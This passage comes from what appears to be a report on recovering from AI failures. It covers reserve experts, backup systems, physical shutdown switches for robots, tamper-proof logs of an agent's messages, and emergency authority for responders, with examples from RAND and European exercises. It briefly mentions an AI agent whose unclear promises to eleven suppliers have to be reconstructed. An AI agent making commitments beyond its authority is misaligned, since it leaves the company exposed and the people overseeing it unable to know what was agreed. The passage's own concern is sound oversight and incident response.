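Recovering from an AI failure takes spare staff, because some people have to do the failed system's work while others find out what went wrong. Few organisations can keep experts in reserve, so most may have to borrow them. Participants in the RAND exercise noted that most AI specialists work for private companies and that the government might need partnerships with the laboratories. It would have to negotiate these in advance, because contracts are hard to draft during a cyberattack.

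Responders need equipment that the failure hasn't disabled and that nobody else can withhold. Hugging Face learned this when it had to find another model during an incident. Participants in the RAND exercise wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, and some wanted shutdown switches physically built into robots in case an attacker controlled the software.

**Access to logs.** The engineer can't decide what to tell the eleven suppliers until she knows exactly what the agent promised them, so the company should keep copies of the agent's messages where it can't alter them. Governments have a harder time getting the information they need. In the European exercises, ministers had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model, and participants wanted independent experts who could check it.

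US aviation rules allow a pilot in command to break any flight rule as far as an emergency requires, and the authorities can ask for a written report afterwards. A company could similarly allow its responders to skip or change any step in the playbook to stop harm, and to spend up to a fixed amount, provided that they tell the incident commander and record what they did and why. Without such a rule, people improvise only if they are willing to take the risk personally, as Google's employee was when he offered his credit card.
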